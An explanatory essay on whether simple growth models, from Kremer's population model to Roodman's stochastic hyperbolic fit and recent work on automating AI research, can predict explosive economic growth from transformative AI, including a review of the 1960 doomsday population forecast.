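# Can simple growth models predict the economic effects of transformative technology?

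## What is a simple growth model, and what counts as explosive growth?

A growth model is a set of equations that describes how an economy's output changes over time. Simple ones have only a few equations, sometimes just one. Economists call a model a toy model when they deliberately keep it small and idealised to isolate one mechanism. Since the 1950s, they have used growth models mostly to study the steady expansion of industrial countries. More recently, some economists and forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) have used much the same equations to ask whether machines that replace human labour could make the world economy grow about ten times as fast as it does now. They call a technology with effects on that scale transformative, and often compare it with farming and industry.

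The usual measure of the world economy is gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, written for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, points out that GWP also equals the number of people times their average income. GWP can therefore double through growth in population, average income, or both.

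### Growth rates and doubling times

GWP currently grows by a little over 3% a year. The International Monetary Fund put growth at 3.5% for 2025 and forecast 3.1% for 2026 and 3.4% for 2027, according to The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026).

An economy that grows by a fraction g each year doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years, where ln is the natural logarithm. That is about 23 years at 3% growth and about 2.6 years at 30%. Over twenty years, output multiplies by about 1.8 at 3% growth, which is less than one doubling, and by about 190 at 30%, which is more than seven.

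Both of these are cases of exponential growth, meaning growth by a constant percentage each year, so the doubling time stays the same. An economy that grew by 0.1% a year forever would be growing exponentially, even though in everyday speech "exponential" means fast. Growth is superexponential when the percentage rate keeps rising, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. Over the very long run, world economic growth has sped up in roughly this way. Davidson cites estimates that ten thousand years ago GWP took around 3,000 years to double, though figures for so early a period are highly uncertain.

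### What goes into output

Most growth models contain a production function, a formula that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. One common version, which Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, use for part of their argument, is

Y = A × L^0.7 × K^0.3

Here Y is output, L is labour (workers) and K is capital (machines, buildings, computers). A is total factor productivity, or TFP, which is the part of output that the amounts of capital and labour do not explain. Economists usually interpret it as technology and efficiency.

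If all three inputs start at 1, output is also 1. Doubling capital alone raises output by only 23%. If capital keeps growing one unit at a time while labour and technology stay fixed, the step from nine units to ten adds just 6% of the original output. Economists call this diminishing returns, and Davidson illustrates it with laptops. The first billion new laptops raise output noticeably if they go to the workers who would gain most from them. After ten billion, another billion makes little difference because nobody is left to use them. If labour doubles along with capital, however, output doubles exactly, much as a second identical factory with its own staff doubles production.

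Technology behaves differently, because one person's use of an idea doesn't stop others from using it. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, borrows an example from the economist Paul Romer: people once used iron oxide only as a pigment, and later they put it on plastic tape to make videocassettes. The raw material was the same, but people had learned a better way to use it. In the formula, technology (A) multiplies everything else, so doubling A, L and K together quadruples output.

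A modeller then has to decide which inputs the model will explain. An input is endogenous if the model explains how it changes. Capital is nearly always endogenous. Each year people invest part of output in new machines, while some of the old machines wear out. An input is exogenous if the modeller takes its path from outside the model, for instance by taking the future number of workers from United Nations population projections. An endogenous input that people can increase by investing output is also called an accumulable input.

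The economist Robert Solow, whose models from the 1950s still open most courses on growth, treated labour and technology as exogenous and assumed that technology improves at a fixed rate. Capital has diminishing returns, so it cannot sustain growth on its own, and in the long run the economy in his model grows at a steady rate set by the exogenous inputs. Roodman objects that Solow in effect built constant growth into the model. Most of the steady-growth forecasts that people use share this feature. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) reviewed papers that project GWP to 2100 and found that all of them treated labour as exogenous and most assumed technology would advance at a constant exponential rate.

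Roodman gives an example in which every input is endogenous, meaning that investment can increase it. An economy has one unit each of labour, capital, human capital (skills and education) and technology, and it produces one unit of output. Over a generation, it invests enough to add one unit to each input. Doubling labour, capital and human capital doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. Investment is now four times as large, so it adds four units to each input, raising each from 2 to 6, and output reaches 6 × 6 = 36. Output therefore grows fourfold in the first generation and ninefold in the second. If technology instead stays at one unit, output goes 1, 2, 4, 8, which is ordinary exponential growth.

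Davidson notes that a model with more endogenous inputs covers more of the world and could explain more of it, but also contains more to dispute.

### One equation for steady and accelerating growth

Some models leave the separate inputs out altogether and make the growth rate depend on the size of the economy alone:

growth rate = s × y^B

In this equation, y is output, s is a constant that sets the general pace, and the exponent B measures how strongly the growth rate responds to output. Each time output doubles, the growth rate is multiplied by 2^B. If B is 0, the growth rate is always s, and growth is exponential. If B is below 0, growth slows as the economy gets larger. At B = −1, for example, output rises by the same absolute amount every year. If B is above 0, growth speeds up as the economy gets larger, and output goes to infinity at a finite date.

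The reason takes two lines of algebra. The growth rate is the yearly increase in y divided by y, so the equation is the same as dy/dt = s × y^(1+B). Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, gives the solution, which one can write as

y^(−B) = y0^(−B) − s × B × t

where y0 is output at the start and t is the number of years since. The left-hand side gets smaller as output gets larger. The right-hand side falls by the same amount, s × B, every year, so it must reach zero, and at that moment y is infinite. The date is t = 1/(s × B × y0^B).

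An economy with y0 = 1 and s = 0.03 has size 1 and starts out growing at 3% a year. With B = 1, the first doubling takes about 17 years, the second about 8 and the third about 4. Each doubling takes half as long as the last, so infinitely many fit into about 33 years. The table compares this case with B = 0 and B = 0.55, the value Roodman estimated from GWP data going back to 10,000 BCE.

| B | Growth rate once output has doubled | Output after 30 years | Growth rate reaches 30% after | Output reaches infinity after |
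|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 2.5 | never | never |
| 0.55 | 4.4% | 3.5 | about 55 years | about 61 years |
| 1 | 6% | 10 | 30 years | about 33 years |

These numbers only illustrate the model. The starting values were chosen for convenience, and a real forecast would have to estimate s and B together from data. The table shows that output can reach infinity even when B is well below 1. Any B above 0 is enough, and a smaller B only postpones the date. In both accelerating cases, the growth rate rises from 3% to 30% over the first nine-tenths of the time before output reaches infinity, and the rest of the increase happens in the last tenth.

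Mathematicians call this kind of curve hyperbolic, and they call the date at which it goes to infinity a singularity. Here, "singularity" means only a feature of an equation. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, which applies the same mathematics to AI systems that improve AI, doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. Some factor that the model leaves out will prevent that. Similarly, exponential curves often describe the start of a process well, but the process then flattens into an S shape when it meets a limit. A curve can therefore be useful even if its endpoint is impossible, but the endpoint does not show how far along the curve one can safely go.

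### Where explosive growth begins

Davidson defines explosive growth as growth of gross world product (GWP) by more than 30% a year, about ten times the present rate. Erdil and Besiroglu, who wrote their review at the research institute Epoch AI, use a similar threshold, but they require GWP in a given year to exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year. This excludes recoveries from disasters. If a war cut world output by 40% and output then grew by 35% in a year, it would still be below its earlier peak, so the rebound would not count as explosive growth.

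Davidson illustrates the pace of explosive growth by imagining past changes happening ten times faster. Electrifying the factories and homes of Britain and the United States took from about 1880 to 1950, and would have taken seven years at that speed. The first commercial mobile phone went on sale in 1983, cost about $10,000 and gave half an hour of talk for a ten-hour charge. By 2021, about 3.5 billion people used smartphones. That change would have taken about four years. Not every field would have to move this fast, as long as the economy as a whole did. Davidson adds that whether explosive growth would be good depends on its effects on human welfare and the planet.

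The 30% threshold is a convention, and growth of 20% a year would also transform the world. Explosive growth is also distinct from a singularity. An economy that jumped to 35% a year and stayed there would be growing explosively, but its growth would be exponential, so its output would always stay finite. Conversely, an economy on a hyperbolic path might hit a limit at 10% a year and never grow explosively. So evidence against a literal singularity is not by itself evidence against explosive growth, and a record of past acceleration does not establish that growth will ever reach 30%.

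### What a model can be good for

Much of the disagreement over these models arises because people want to use them for different things. The least demanding use is fitting past data, which requires only a curve that passes close to the points. Roodman cites IHME's 2020 model of the coronavirus epidemic in the United States as a warning. IHME took the hump-shaped curve of the outbreaks in Wuhan and Italy, matched its early part to American figures, and projected the rest without modeling how the virus spreads from person to person.

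A model explains the data only if its mechanism really operated. Roodman defends his curve on this ground, arguing that the one-variable equation is a special case of the standard models with several inputs and so has roots in economics that the IHME curve lacked in epidemiology. This is a fair defence of the equation's origins, but it leaves open whether the mechanism operated in, say, medieval China.

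Predicting growth is different from explaining it. Output per head in the United States has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, and a forecaster who extended that trend would have done well for a long time with no theory of where technology comes from. A modeller may also understand why growth sped up in the past and still have no usable forecast, because the future depends on something nobody knows, such as how much human work AI will be able to do.

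Finally, a model can show that an outcome is possible, in the sense that it follows from assumptions economists already take seriously. This was Davidson's main aim. His colleague Ajeya Cotra had estimated a probability of about 80% that AI able to drive growth of 20–30% a year would arrive by 2100, and he wanted to know whether economics gave strong reasons to dismiss such estimates. He concluded that it did not. One credible model that produces explosive growth is enough to refute the claim that growth theory rules it out. But it doesn't establish how likely explosive growth is, because the model's assumptions may never hold.

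Researchers disagree about how many of these purposes simple models can serve. Davidson puts at least 10% on AI-driven explosive growth this century. Erdil and Besiroglu call the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth about even, but warn that the estimate applies economic models outside the range where data have validated them. Roodman takes his own model's infinity as a sign of instability, which could end in collapse as well as in a boom. Holden Karnofsky, in *A note on historical economic growth*, finds accelerating growth a reasonable though ambiguous fit to the past. Ben Garfinkel, the most persistent critic of that fit, said in the online discussion of his essay *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that he would be very surprised if one variable, a noise term and a few stable parameters could capture ten thousand years of economic history.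 Ord accepts that a hyperbolic model could succeed over a limited range, but objects that the functional form, the type of equation chosen before fitting any numbers, can be largely responsible for producing a singularity. The experts in a survey that Davidson cites expected income per head to grow by about 2.1% a year on average up to 2100. All of them thought it 90% likely that the average would stay below 5%, although nobody had asked them about explosive growth or shown them the figures from before 1900.

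## How do the models get explosive growth from machines that replace labour?

### More people, more ideas

Since any number of people can use the same idea, a larger population should produce more inventions for everyone. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, turned this observation into a model of the last million years. Output depends on technology A, population p and a fixed amount of land:

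Y = A × p^α

The exponent α is below 1 because labour on a fixed amount of land has diminishing returns. Kremer then assumes, following Thomas Malthus, that population grows when income per head is above a certain level and shrinks when it is below. A better plough therefore makes people richer only until population growth brings income per head back down to that level. If α is 2/3, a 10% improvement in technology eventually supports about 33% more people at the old standard of living.

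Kremer also assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many others there are. Technology then grows at the rate g × p, where g is research productivity per person. Population follows technology and grows at the rate

g × p / (1 − α)

Doubling the population doubles its growth rate. This is the accelerating equation with B = 1 and with population in place of output. If technology improved at a fixed rate instead, the population's growth rate would not depend on its size.

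Kremer tested the prediction on population estimates from one million BCE to 1990. In the year 1 there were about 170 million people, and the population was growing by 0.06% a year. By 1800 there were 900 million, growing by 0.6%, and by 1960 there were 3 billion, growing by 2%. Across the series, each extra billion people was associated with annual population growth about half a percentage point higher. The early figures are uncertain, and critics dispute how much anyone can infer from them. Kremer also compared societies that had no contact with each other, which does not depend on the global series. Those with more land, and so more people to begin with, had faster technological change. The societies have to be isolated for the comparison to work, because otherwise they can adopt each other's technology. Kremer points out that Belgium had fewer people than Zaire, but Belgians could use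 technology that people elsewhere had invented.

### Why the acceleration stopped

World population growth peaked in the 1960s and then fell, which the simple version of the model cannot explain. Kremer's fuller version drops the assumption that population adjusts to technology immediately. As technological progress speeds up, population growth lags behind, and income per head starts to rise. Higher income leads to faster population growth in poor societies, but in rich ones it leads people to have fewer children, partly because parents' time is worth more and people spend longer in education. Income eventually passes the point where the effect reverses, and population growth declines.

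Davidson dates the break in the feedback loop between ideas, output and population to around 1880. Until then, more ideas led to more output, more output to more people, and more people to more ideas. Afterwards, people had fewer children as they grew richer, so more output no longer led to more potential inventors. Income per head in the leading economies has grown at a roughly constant rate since about 1900, as one would expect without the loop. This explanation covers both the long acceleration and the steady century that followed, which counts in its favour. But it is weaker as a test of the theory, because Kremer already knew that fertility had fallen when he wrote the model.

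To explain why growth became constant, economists add that ideas get harder to find. A semi-endogenous growth model is one in which research drives technology but each further advance takes more research than the last. Its central equation is

dA/dt = d × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here L is the number of researchers and d is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much a larger research workforce helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if it is lower, they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology, d × L^λ / A^β. That rate can stay constant only if L^λ rises as fast as A^β, which means that

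growth rate of technology = (λ/β) × growth rate of researchers

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, 2020) estimates λ/β at about 0.32 for US total factor productivity. At that value, the number of researchers has to grow by about 3% a year to keep technology growing by 1% a year. If the number of researchers stops growing, technological growth falls towards zero.

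Kremer's rough calibration implies a ratio of 2, six times as high, because he assumed that technology grew by 2% a year while population grew by 1%. The number of researchers has grown much faster than the population, so counting researchers instead gives a much lower ratio, which probably explains a good part of the gap. Whether machines can set off explosive growth depends on this ratio.

### Machines that do research

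Suppose that a piece of software can do everything a human AI researcher does. Anyone with enough computers can then run many copies of it. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates the number of copies as the quality of the algorithms times the available computing power, divided by the computing power that one copy needs. If computing power stays fixed, this becomes L = C × A, where A now stands for the quality of AI algorithms and C is a constant. Putting C × A in place of L in the research equation gives

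dA/dt = d × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

The growth rate of A is therefore proportional to A^(λ−β). When A doubles, the number of AI researchers doubles too, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ. Ideas also become harder to find, which divides it by 2^β. If λ is larger than β, growth is hyperbolic. If they are equal, growth is exponential, and if λ is smaller, growth slows down.

A small difference between λ and β can change the outcome. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, each doubling of A takes about 7% less time than the one before, so infinitely many doublings take only about 15 times as long as the first. Swapping the two values makes each doubling take about 7% longer than the last, and there is no explosion. Even in the explosive case, progress speeds up slowly at first. After ten doublings, the algorithms are about a thousand times better, but progress is only twice as fast as at the start.

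Researchers usually judge which case applies by looking at past growth. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains that if the quality of algorithms has grown faster than the research inputs that produced it, the conventional model implies an explosion once AI does the research. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) brings together several estimates. The computing power needed for a given AI capability has roughly halved every year, while the number of AI researchers has grown a little more slowly, which puts λ/β just above 1 for software. Computer chips have doubled in efficiency about every 18 months, while the research workforce has grown only one fifth as fast, so the ratio for chips is about 5. Both figures assume that all the progress came from the field's own researchers. If some of it came from experiments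 on larger computers or from discoveries in other industries, the true ratios are lower.

The ratio might also change once machines do the research. Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu argue that as a larger share of the population went into research, the average ability of researchers fell. Correcting for this raises the estimate for the whole economy from about 1/3 to 3/5. The correction is relevant to AI because a laboratory can copy its best system as often as it likes, so adding researchers need not lower their average ability. Trammell and Korinek add that a bigger research budget could pay for larger AI systems as well as more of them, whereas human researchers are separate brains that communicate slowly. But they also note that returns might be lower if progress depends on information from factories, hospitals and customers, because millions of virtual researchers would soon have to wait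 for the rest of the economy to produce more of it.

Even at 1/3, automating research would have some effect. Trammell and Korinek calculate that, if production still needed human workers, long-run technological growth would rise from a third of the population growth rate to half of it. Growth could surge temporarily before settling at that rate. By one estimate of the human brain's computing power, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers if AI software were as efficient as the brain. That is roughly the number of human researchers in the world, and the stock of chips has been doubling about every ten months.

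### Machines that do everything else

Explosive growth in the world economy requires machines to produce ordinary goods and services, not just better algorithms. In the simplest case that Trammell and Korinek consider, robots can do every job, including building more robots. If each robot builds the same number of new ones every year, output grows exponentially, even without technological progress. If improving technology lets each robot build more new ones every year than the year before, growth accelerates.

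A more general version allows for some inputs that nobody can increase. Let K stand for all the accumulable inputs together, including machines that do the work of people:

Y = A × K^α

The exponent α now measures the returns to everything that output can buy. Suppose research uses the same inputs, so technology grows at a rate proportional to K^λ / A^β. Suppose also that people reinvest a roughly constant share of output, so K grows in line with Y. The condition for acceleration then follows in three steps.

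1. Since K is proportional to A × K^α, it is also proportional to A^(1/(1−α)).
2. Putting this into the research equation makes the growth rate of technology proportional to A^(λ/(1−α) − β).
3. Growth accelerates if that exponent is positive, which is the same as α + λ/β > 1.

Erdil and Besiroglu apply this condition using Bloom and his co-authors' estimate of 0.32, and find that growth is hyperbolic whenever α is above 0.68. If output can buy more of every input, the argument about the second identical factory implies that α is 1, well above this threshold. Kremer's farming world must meet the same condition, with people as the input that grows with output. The table applies 0.32 to both worlds.

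| What grows with output | α | α + 0.32 | Does growth accelerate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, where land has a share of one third | 0.67 | 0.99 | just short |
| People and tools, where land has a share of one tenth | 0.90 | 1.22 | yes |
| Machines that do research, while people do all their other present work | 0.30 | 0.62 | no |
| Machines that do research and half of other human work | 0.65 | 0.97 | just short |
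| Machines that do all work, where land has a share of 5% | 0.95 | 1.27 | yes |

The land shares for the farming world come from Kremer, who calls one third a generous estimate and used one tenth as an example with capital included. The 5% is slightly above what Trammell and Korinek report for all natural resources today. Applying a modern American research ratio to ancient farmers is questionable, but when we do, the historical acceleration fits the modern estimate only if land mattered fairly little.

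In this formula, machines have to take over slightly more than half of labour's contribution before growth accelerates. The threshold is that low because plentiful machine work is assumed to make up fairly easily for scarce human work. If machine work can't do this easily, the remaining human tasks limit output, and machines have to replace nearly all labour.

The condition also does not determine how fast growth would accelerate. Bloom and his co-authors estimated the ratio of λ to β, and as Trammell and Korinek note, their method does not show whether both numbers are high or both are low. With the values in the last row of the table and initial growth of 3%, output goes to infinity after about 41 years if β is 3. If β is 0.3 and λ is proportionally smaller, it takes about 410 years. Both cases have the same ratio, and so the same answer in the table.

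### From a condition to a forecast

The same equations can produce explosive growth or stagnation. If people remain the researchers and the population stops growing, the number of researchers eventually stops growing too, and technological growth fades. If AI systems become the researchers and workers, their number can grow with output, and Kremer's loop resumes with machines in place of people. For this reason, Davidson concluded that explosive growth and stagnation are both plausible this century.

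Davidson gives three reasons to take explosive growth seriously. One is the restarted loop. Another is that he took models economists had designed for the steady growth of the last century and changed a single assumption, so that capital could substitute very well for labour, and most of the models then predicted explosive growth. The third reason doesn't depend on a model. Growth has sped up greatly over history for reasons that are poorly understood, so about 120 years of steady growth are too few to rule out another increase. This is a reason not to put the probability near zero, but it doesn't help us choose between 5% and 50%. Davidson also considered objections, including that no part of the economy yet shows explosive growth and that some tasks may be hard to automate, and found some of these objections partly convincing.

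Erdil and Besiroglu reviewed three arguments for explosive growth and nine against, and tried to quantify each. They found that many of the objections had not been quantified. People who say that land or energy will limit growth, for example, rarely work out the growth rate at which the limit would take effect. They took regulation more seriously but judged it unlikely to prevent explosive growth, because governments would have to restrict something extremely valuable for decades across most of the world. They compare this to Britain's ban on exporting machinery and on the emigration of skilled workers. Smugglers got around the ban from the 1780s onwards, and the government had abandoned it by the 1840s. The comparison is only partly apt, since Britain was trying to stop its rivals from using machines that it used itself, while a government worried about AI might want to limit its use at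 home. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth at about even, so they must think explosive growth is fairly likely if the automation happens.

A more recent paper, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), combines the feedback loop through research with the one through the wider economy. Its model divides research into sectors that help each other; for example, better chips help software research. Suppose the number of AI researchers depends on the quality of chips times the quality of algorithms, and that λ/β is 0.6 in each field. Neither field would grow explosively alone, because 0.6 is below 1. But doubling the number of AI researchers eventually multiplies quality in each field by 2^0.6, or about 1.5. Together, the two improvements multiply the number of researchers by about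 2.3, which is more than the original doubling.

The model adds an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome the rising difficulty of finding ideas. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, in World Commerce Review, expresses this condition in terms of money: each dollar the economy spends on running AI must eventually return more than a dollar of output.

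They also ran a simple simulation, calibrated to trends in AI progress. With software research fully automated and 5% of the work automated in other sectors, it reached a singularity within six years. The simulation takes that automation as given, so it does not predict a calendar date for the singularity. The 5% is surprisingly low given the table above, because with the whole-economy estimate of 0.32, automating another 5% of ordinary work would bring the sum to only about 0.66. Most of the acceleration in the simulation must therefore come from the much higher returns that recent trends imply for AI research itself. The result is most open to doubt on the size of those returns and whether they would last once AI did the research. The economists found that the result still held with bottlenecks, provided that the automation of tasks advanced fast enough.

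### Do many models agree?

Erdil and Besiroglu say standard models consistently predict explosive growth once AI can substitute for human labour in most or all tasks, and they count this as evidence for such growth. They say the prediction holds in models with and without endogenous technology, with increasing or constant returns, and with delays in investment.

Economists disagree about where technology comes from, and their models differ accordingly, but the models share the most important assumption, which is that output can buy more workers. This gives each model the same strong feedback loop, in which more output buys more inputs and more inputs produce more output. Ten models that agree for this reason are evidence that growth would explode if machines replaced nearly all labour. They don't show whether machines will do so, and they shouldn't be counted as ten independent pieces of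 evidence that growth will explode.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will replace nearly all labour this century, and a 70% chance of explosive growth if it does. The chance of explosive growth by this route is then 14%. If several more models lead them to raise the 70% to 90%, the overall chance rises only to 18%. Evidence about what AI will be able to do could change it much more.

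Forecasts of steady growth also agree partly because they share an assumption. The projections to 2100 that Davidson reviewed all treated labour as exogenous, which assumes that people will go on doing the work.

The models' predictions also vary more than the claim suggests. When machines take over production, nearly all the models that Trammell and Korinek review predict much faster growth. For example, if land is a fixed input and technology improves by 1% a year, a rate set outside the model, output would grow by about 20% a year, still below the 30% threshold. When machines take over only research, the predictions differ. Growth explodes if λ exceeds β and otherwise settles at a constant rate. In some models, experiments have to be done in sequence, which caps the speed of progress however many researchers there are. In others, companies invest in an invention only if they expect to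 profit from it for some time before a better one replaces it. Faster invention shortens that time, so automating research may not raise growth at all.

Defenders of the models have a good reply to the charge that the models share assumptions. They presented the result as conditional from the start, and even a conditional result was worth establishing, because many people doubt that very capable AI could make the economy grow ten times faster. The models also differ on points that critics attack. Many doubts concern the theory of ideas, so Erdil and Besiroglu built a version with no technological progress. In it, people invest part of output in ordinary capital and part in computers that run AI workers. They put the cost of computing power equal to one human brain at about $15,000. Growth then exceeds 30% a year if the economy saves at least 20% of its output, which many countries have done.

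That version avoids a disputed theory but depends heavily on an uncertain number, the computing power needed to match a brain. If it takes ten times as much, the high end of the estimates they use, an AI worker costs $150,000, and the economy would have to save all its output to reach 30% growth. They expect falling hardware prices to make up for this over ten or twenty years. They also left out the cost of robot bodies, and concede that doubling the number of workers is easier to imagine than doubling what each person consumes without any new technology.

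Erdil and Besiroglu also consider a case in which machines become almost free for 90% of tasks and people do the other 10%. Output could then rise a hundredfold, under a middling assumption about how well tasks substitute for each other. Growth could return to normal after this one-time rise, but if the rise took less than about 17 years, growth would average above 30% a year during it. They trust this argument less than their others because nobody knows what share of tasks people would keep or how long the change would take.

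The models share the premise that machines can generally replace workers. Trammell and Korinek find that capital and labour still complement each other, so this is not yet true, but they expect it to become true eventually. If machines that do all human work can be built at some price, rising wages will one day make them worth buying, even if they never get cheaper. This argument doesn't establish when that will happen, and it assumes that wages keep rising until then, which a century of stagnation could prevent.

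## How well does a hyperbolic curve fit history, and how have its forecasts fared?

The first famous forecast from a hyperbolic curve was about world population rather than economic output. In *Doomsday*, Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) fitted such a curve to population and found that it went to infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Their subtitle made the forecast conditional on population growing as it had for the previous two thousand years.

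### A date for infinite population

The three authors took 24 estimates of world population from the literature, running from the start of the Common Era to 1958, as Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*. They then fitted the accelerating equation with population N in place of output:

growth rate of N = a × N^k

The best-fitting value of k was about 1, as in Kremer's later model. When k is 1, population equals a constant divided by the number of years left until the final date.

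Roodman summarises why they expected a curve of this kind. If two groups that don't interact each grow by 1% a year, their combined population also grows by 1%, so exponential growth requires no contact between people. But people compete for land and food, which slows growth, and copy each other's inventions, which speeds it up. Either way, the growth rate depends on the size of the population.

The table uses a constant of 200 billion, a round number that makes the curve pass close to the 1960 population, and counts the years left until the start of 2027. The estimates come from the historical series Roodman compiled.

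| Year | Curve (billions) | Estimated population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| 1000 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| 1500 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| 1700 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| 1820 | 0.97 | 1.04 |
| 1900 | 1.57 | 1.56 |
| 1960 | 2.99 | 3.04 |
| 1980 | 4.26 | 4.44 |
| 1990 | 5.41 | 5.27 |
| 2000 | 7.41 | 6.08 |
| 2010 | 11.8 | 6.87 |
| 2019 | 25.0 | 7.62 |

A hyperbolic curve with two parameters stays within 8% of the estimates from 1700 to 1960. It is about 40% too low for the year 1, although the estimate for that year could be wrong by 75%.

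The exact day was partly a joke. Roodman suspects that the authors chose the date somewhat informally and then fitted the rest of the curve around it. The data also leave the date uncertain. *End of the world in 2026?*, an interactive web page, notes that a date around 2100 fits reasonably well too, with a slightly different exponent. Von Foerster told reporters that our great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death", but according to Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D*, he did not believe it. He wanted to show that a population growing at an ever faster rate was heading for trouble, and to argue for birth control. In 1962 the three authors published a follow-up whose title contrasted "projections", which show what would happen if a trend continued, with "forecasts", which claim that it will continue.

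### What happened to the population forecast

In early October 2026, five weeks before the forecast date, the world's population is a little over 8 billion and growing by less than 1% a year. Roodman notes that the growth rate peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and has since fallen by half.

For a long time, though, the forecast seemed to be doing well. Umpleby's list of follow-up articles in *Papers on World Population* includes his own 1987 article "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and Willms finds population ahead of the curve as late as 1994. But population was slightly behind the rounded curve in the table by 1990, so whether it was ahead in those years depends on the constants used.

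The growth rate departed from the curve much earlier. When k is 1, the growth rate on the curve is 1 divided by the number of years left. That was 1.7% in 1968, when actual growth was higher, and 2.5% in 1987, when actual growth was about 1.7%. The two crossed around 1974. Population stayed near the curve for another fifteen years only because it had already risen above it. Whether growth is still speeding up is therefore a better test of a hyperbolic forecast than the level, which can look right long after the acceleration has stopped.

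The curve also had to fail well before its final date, because it implies that population would grow by 10% in 2017, which is faster than births could achieve. Output has no such biological limit, since factories can make machines much faster than people can raise children. That is one reason later researchers turned from population to GWP.

### Putting chance inside the growth process

Roodman's paper is the most careful attempt to fit a hyperbolic curve to gross world product. It dates from June 2020 and uses data through 2019, although he didn't post it to a preprint server until May 2026.

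Roodman wanted to correct a flaw in how earlier researchers had handled chance. Kremer predicted the growth in each period from the population at its start and treated the rest as a separate error. But if growth depends on size, an accident that changes the economy's size in one century also changes its growth in every later century. An earlier invention of the wheel, for instance, would bring forward everything that followed. These errors build up and make very high outcomes more likely than Kremer's method allows. His method is also inconsistent when the gaps between observations vary, because a model of five-year growth with simple errors does not turn into a ten-year model with simple errors. The gaps in Roodman's data range from nine to 5,000 years.

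His solution was to add a random push at every instant, using a branch of mathematics that financial economists use to price options. Over a very short time dt, output Y changes by

dY = (s × Y^(1+B) + δ × Y) × dt + σ × √(Y × Y^(1+B)) × dW

The first term is the accelerating growth described earlier. In the second, δ is usually negative and stands for decay, such as machines wearing out or people forgetting skills. In the last term, which represents chance, dW is a random step up or down and σ sets the size of the steps. Roodman chose this form for the random term because it gives an exact formula for the probability of any level of output at any later date. He concedes that this choice may misstate how large a role chance played in history.

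To check the method, Roodman generated thousands of artificial histories from the equation with B set at 0.552, then estimated B from each. His estimates were typically off by about 0.05, and those from Kremer's method by about 0.14. The comparison favours Roodman's method because his own model produced the histories.

The real data begin in 10,000 BCE with 4 million people living on $400 a year each, in 1990 dollars, for a GWP of $1.6 billion. They end in 2019 with a GWP of $73.6 trillion. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated incomes for only a few early dates, and Roodman assumes that between those dates income per head rose and fell with population. This assumption goes wrong at the Black Death, whose European survivors probably became richer. In Roodman's series, average income falls between 1300 and 1400 because population did. He gives the oldest figures about a third as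 much weight as modern ones.

His estimate of 0.55 for B has a standard error of 0.05, and his statistical test firmly rejects a constant growth rate for the whole period. He had hoped that adding chance would make infinite output possible but not inevitable. Instead, starting from GWP in 2019, his model puts the probability that output never goes to infinity at about 10^−69. Half of the simulated futures reach infinity by 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. All of these figures assume that the equation is right, and the 10^−69 is only the probability that bad luck would stop the explosion if the equation held forever.

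### How the model does against its own data

When Roodman runs the model forward from 10,000 BCE, actual gross world product mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated histories. But the simulated histories differ enormously. In one set of twenty, one economy goes to infinity by 3000 BCE, while others have not done so by 5000 CE. Staying near the middle of such a wide range is not a very demanding test, especially because Roodman used the same historical series to choose the model's parameters.

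In a harder test, Roodman fitted the model only to the data before each observation, then checked where that observation fell among the model's predictions. GWP in 1820 was at the 95th percentile. Under the model, a value at least that high had about a 5% chance, and a value that extreme in either direction had about a 10% chance. One such miss would mean little, but the observations for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, even though by then the model had been fitted to data that included the start of industrial growth. The four observations since 1990 were all low. If the model were right, one high value would not make the next more likely to be high, so these runs of high and low values are evidence against it. Roodman concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past, and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than earlier history would suggest.

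The next table shows the pattern in growth rates. The middle column is a rough calculation from Roodman's final estimates, which use all the data to 2019. The calculation starts each period from actual GWP and follows the model's median path.

| Period | Growth per year in the model | Actual growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1700–1820 | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| 1820–1870 | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| 1870–1913 | 0.7% | 2.1% |
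| 1913–1950 | 1.2% | 1.8% |
| 1950–1970 | 1.6% | 4.9% |
| 1970–1990 | 3.0% | 3.5% |
| 1990–2010 | 4.8% | 3.5% |
| 2010–2019 | 6.4% | 3.6% |

The equation has a single smooth acceleration, so its fit is a compromise between a burst of growth that came earlier than the curve allows and the flat growth rates that followed. Growth rates have stayed flat since 2019. On the median path, GWP would have risen by about two thirds between 2019 and 2026. At 3.5% a year, the International Monetary Fund's figure for 2025, it would have risen by 27%.

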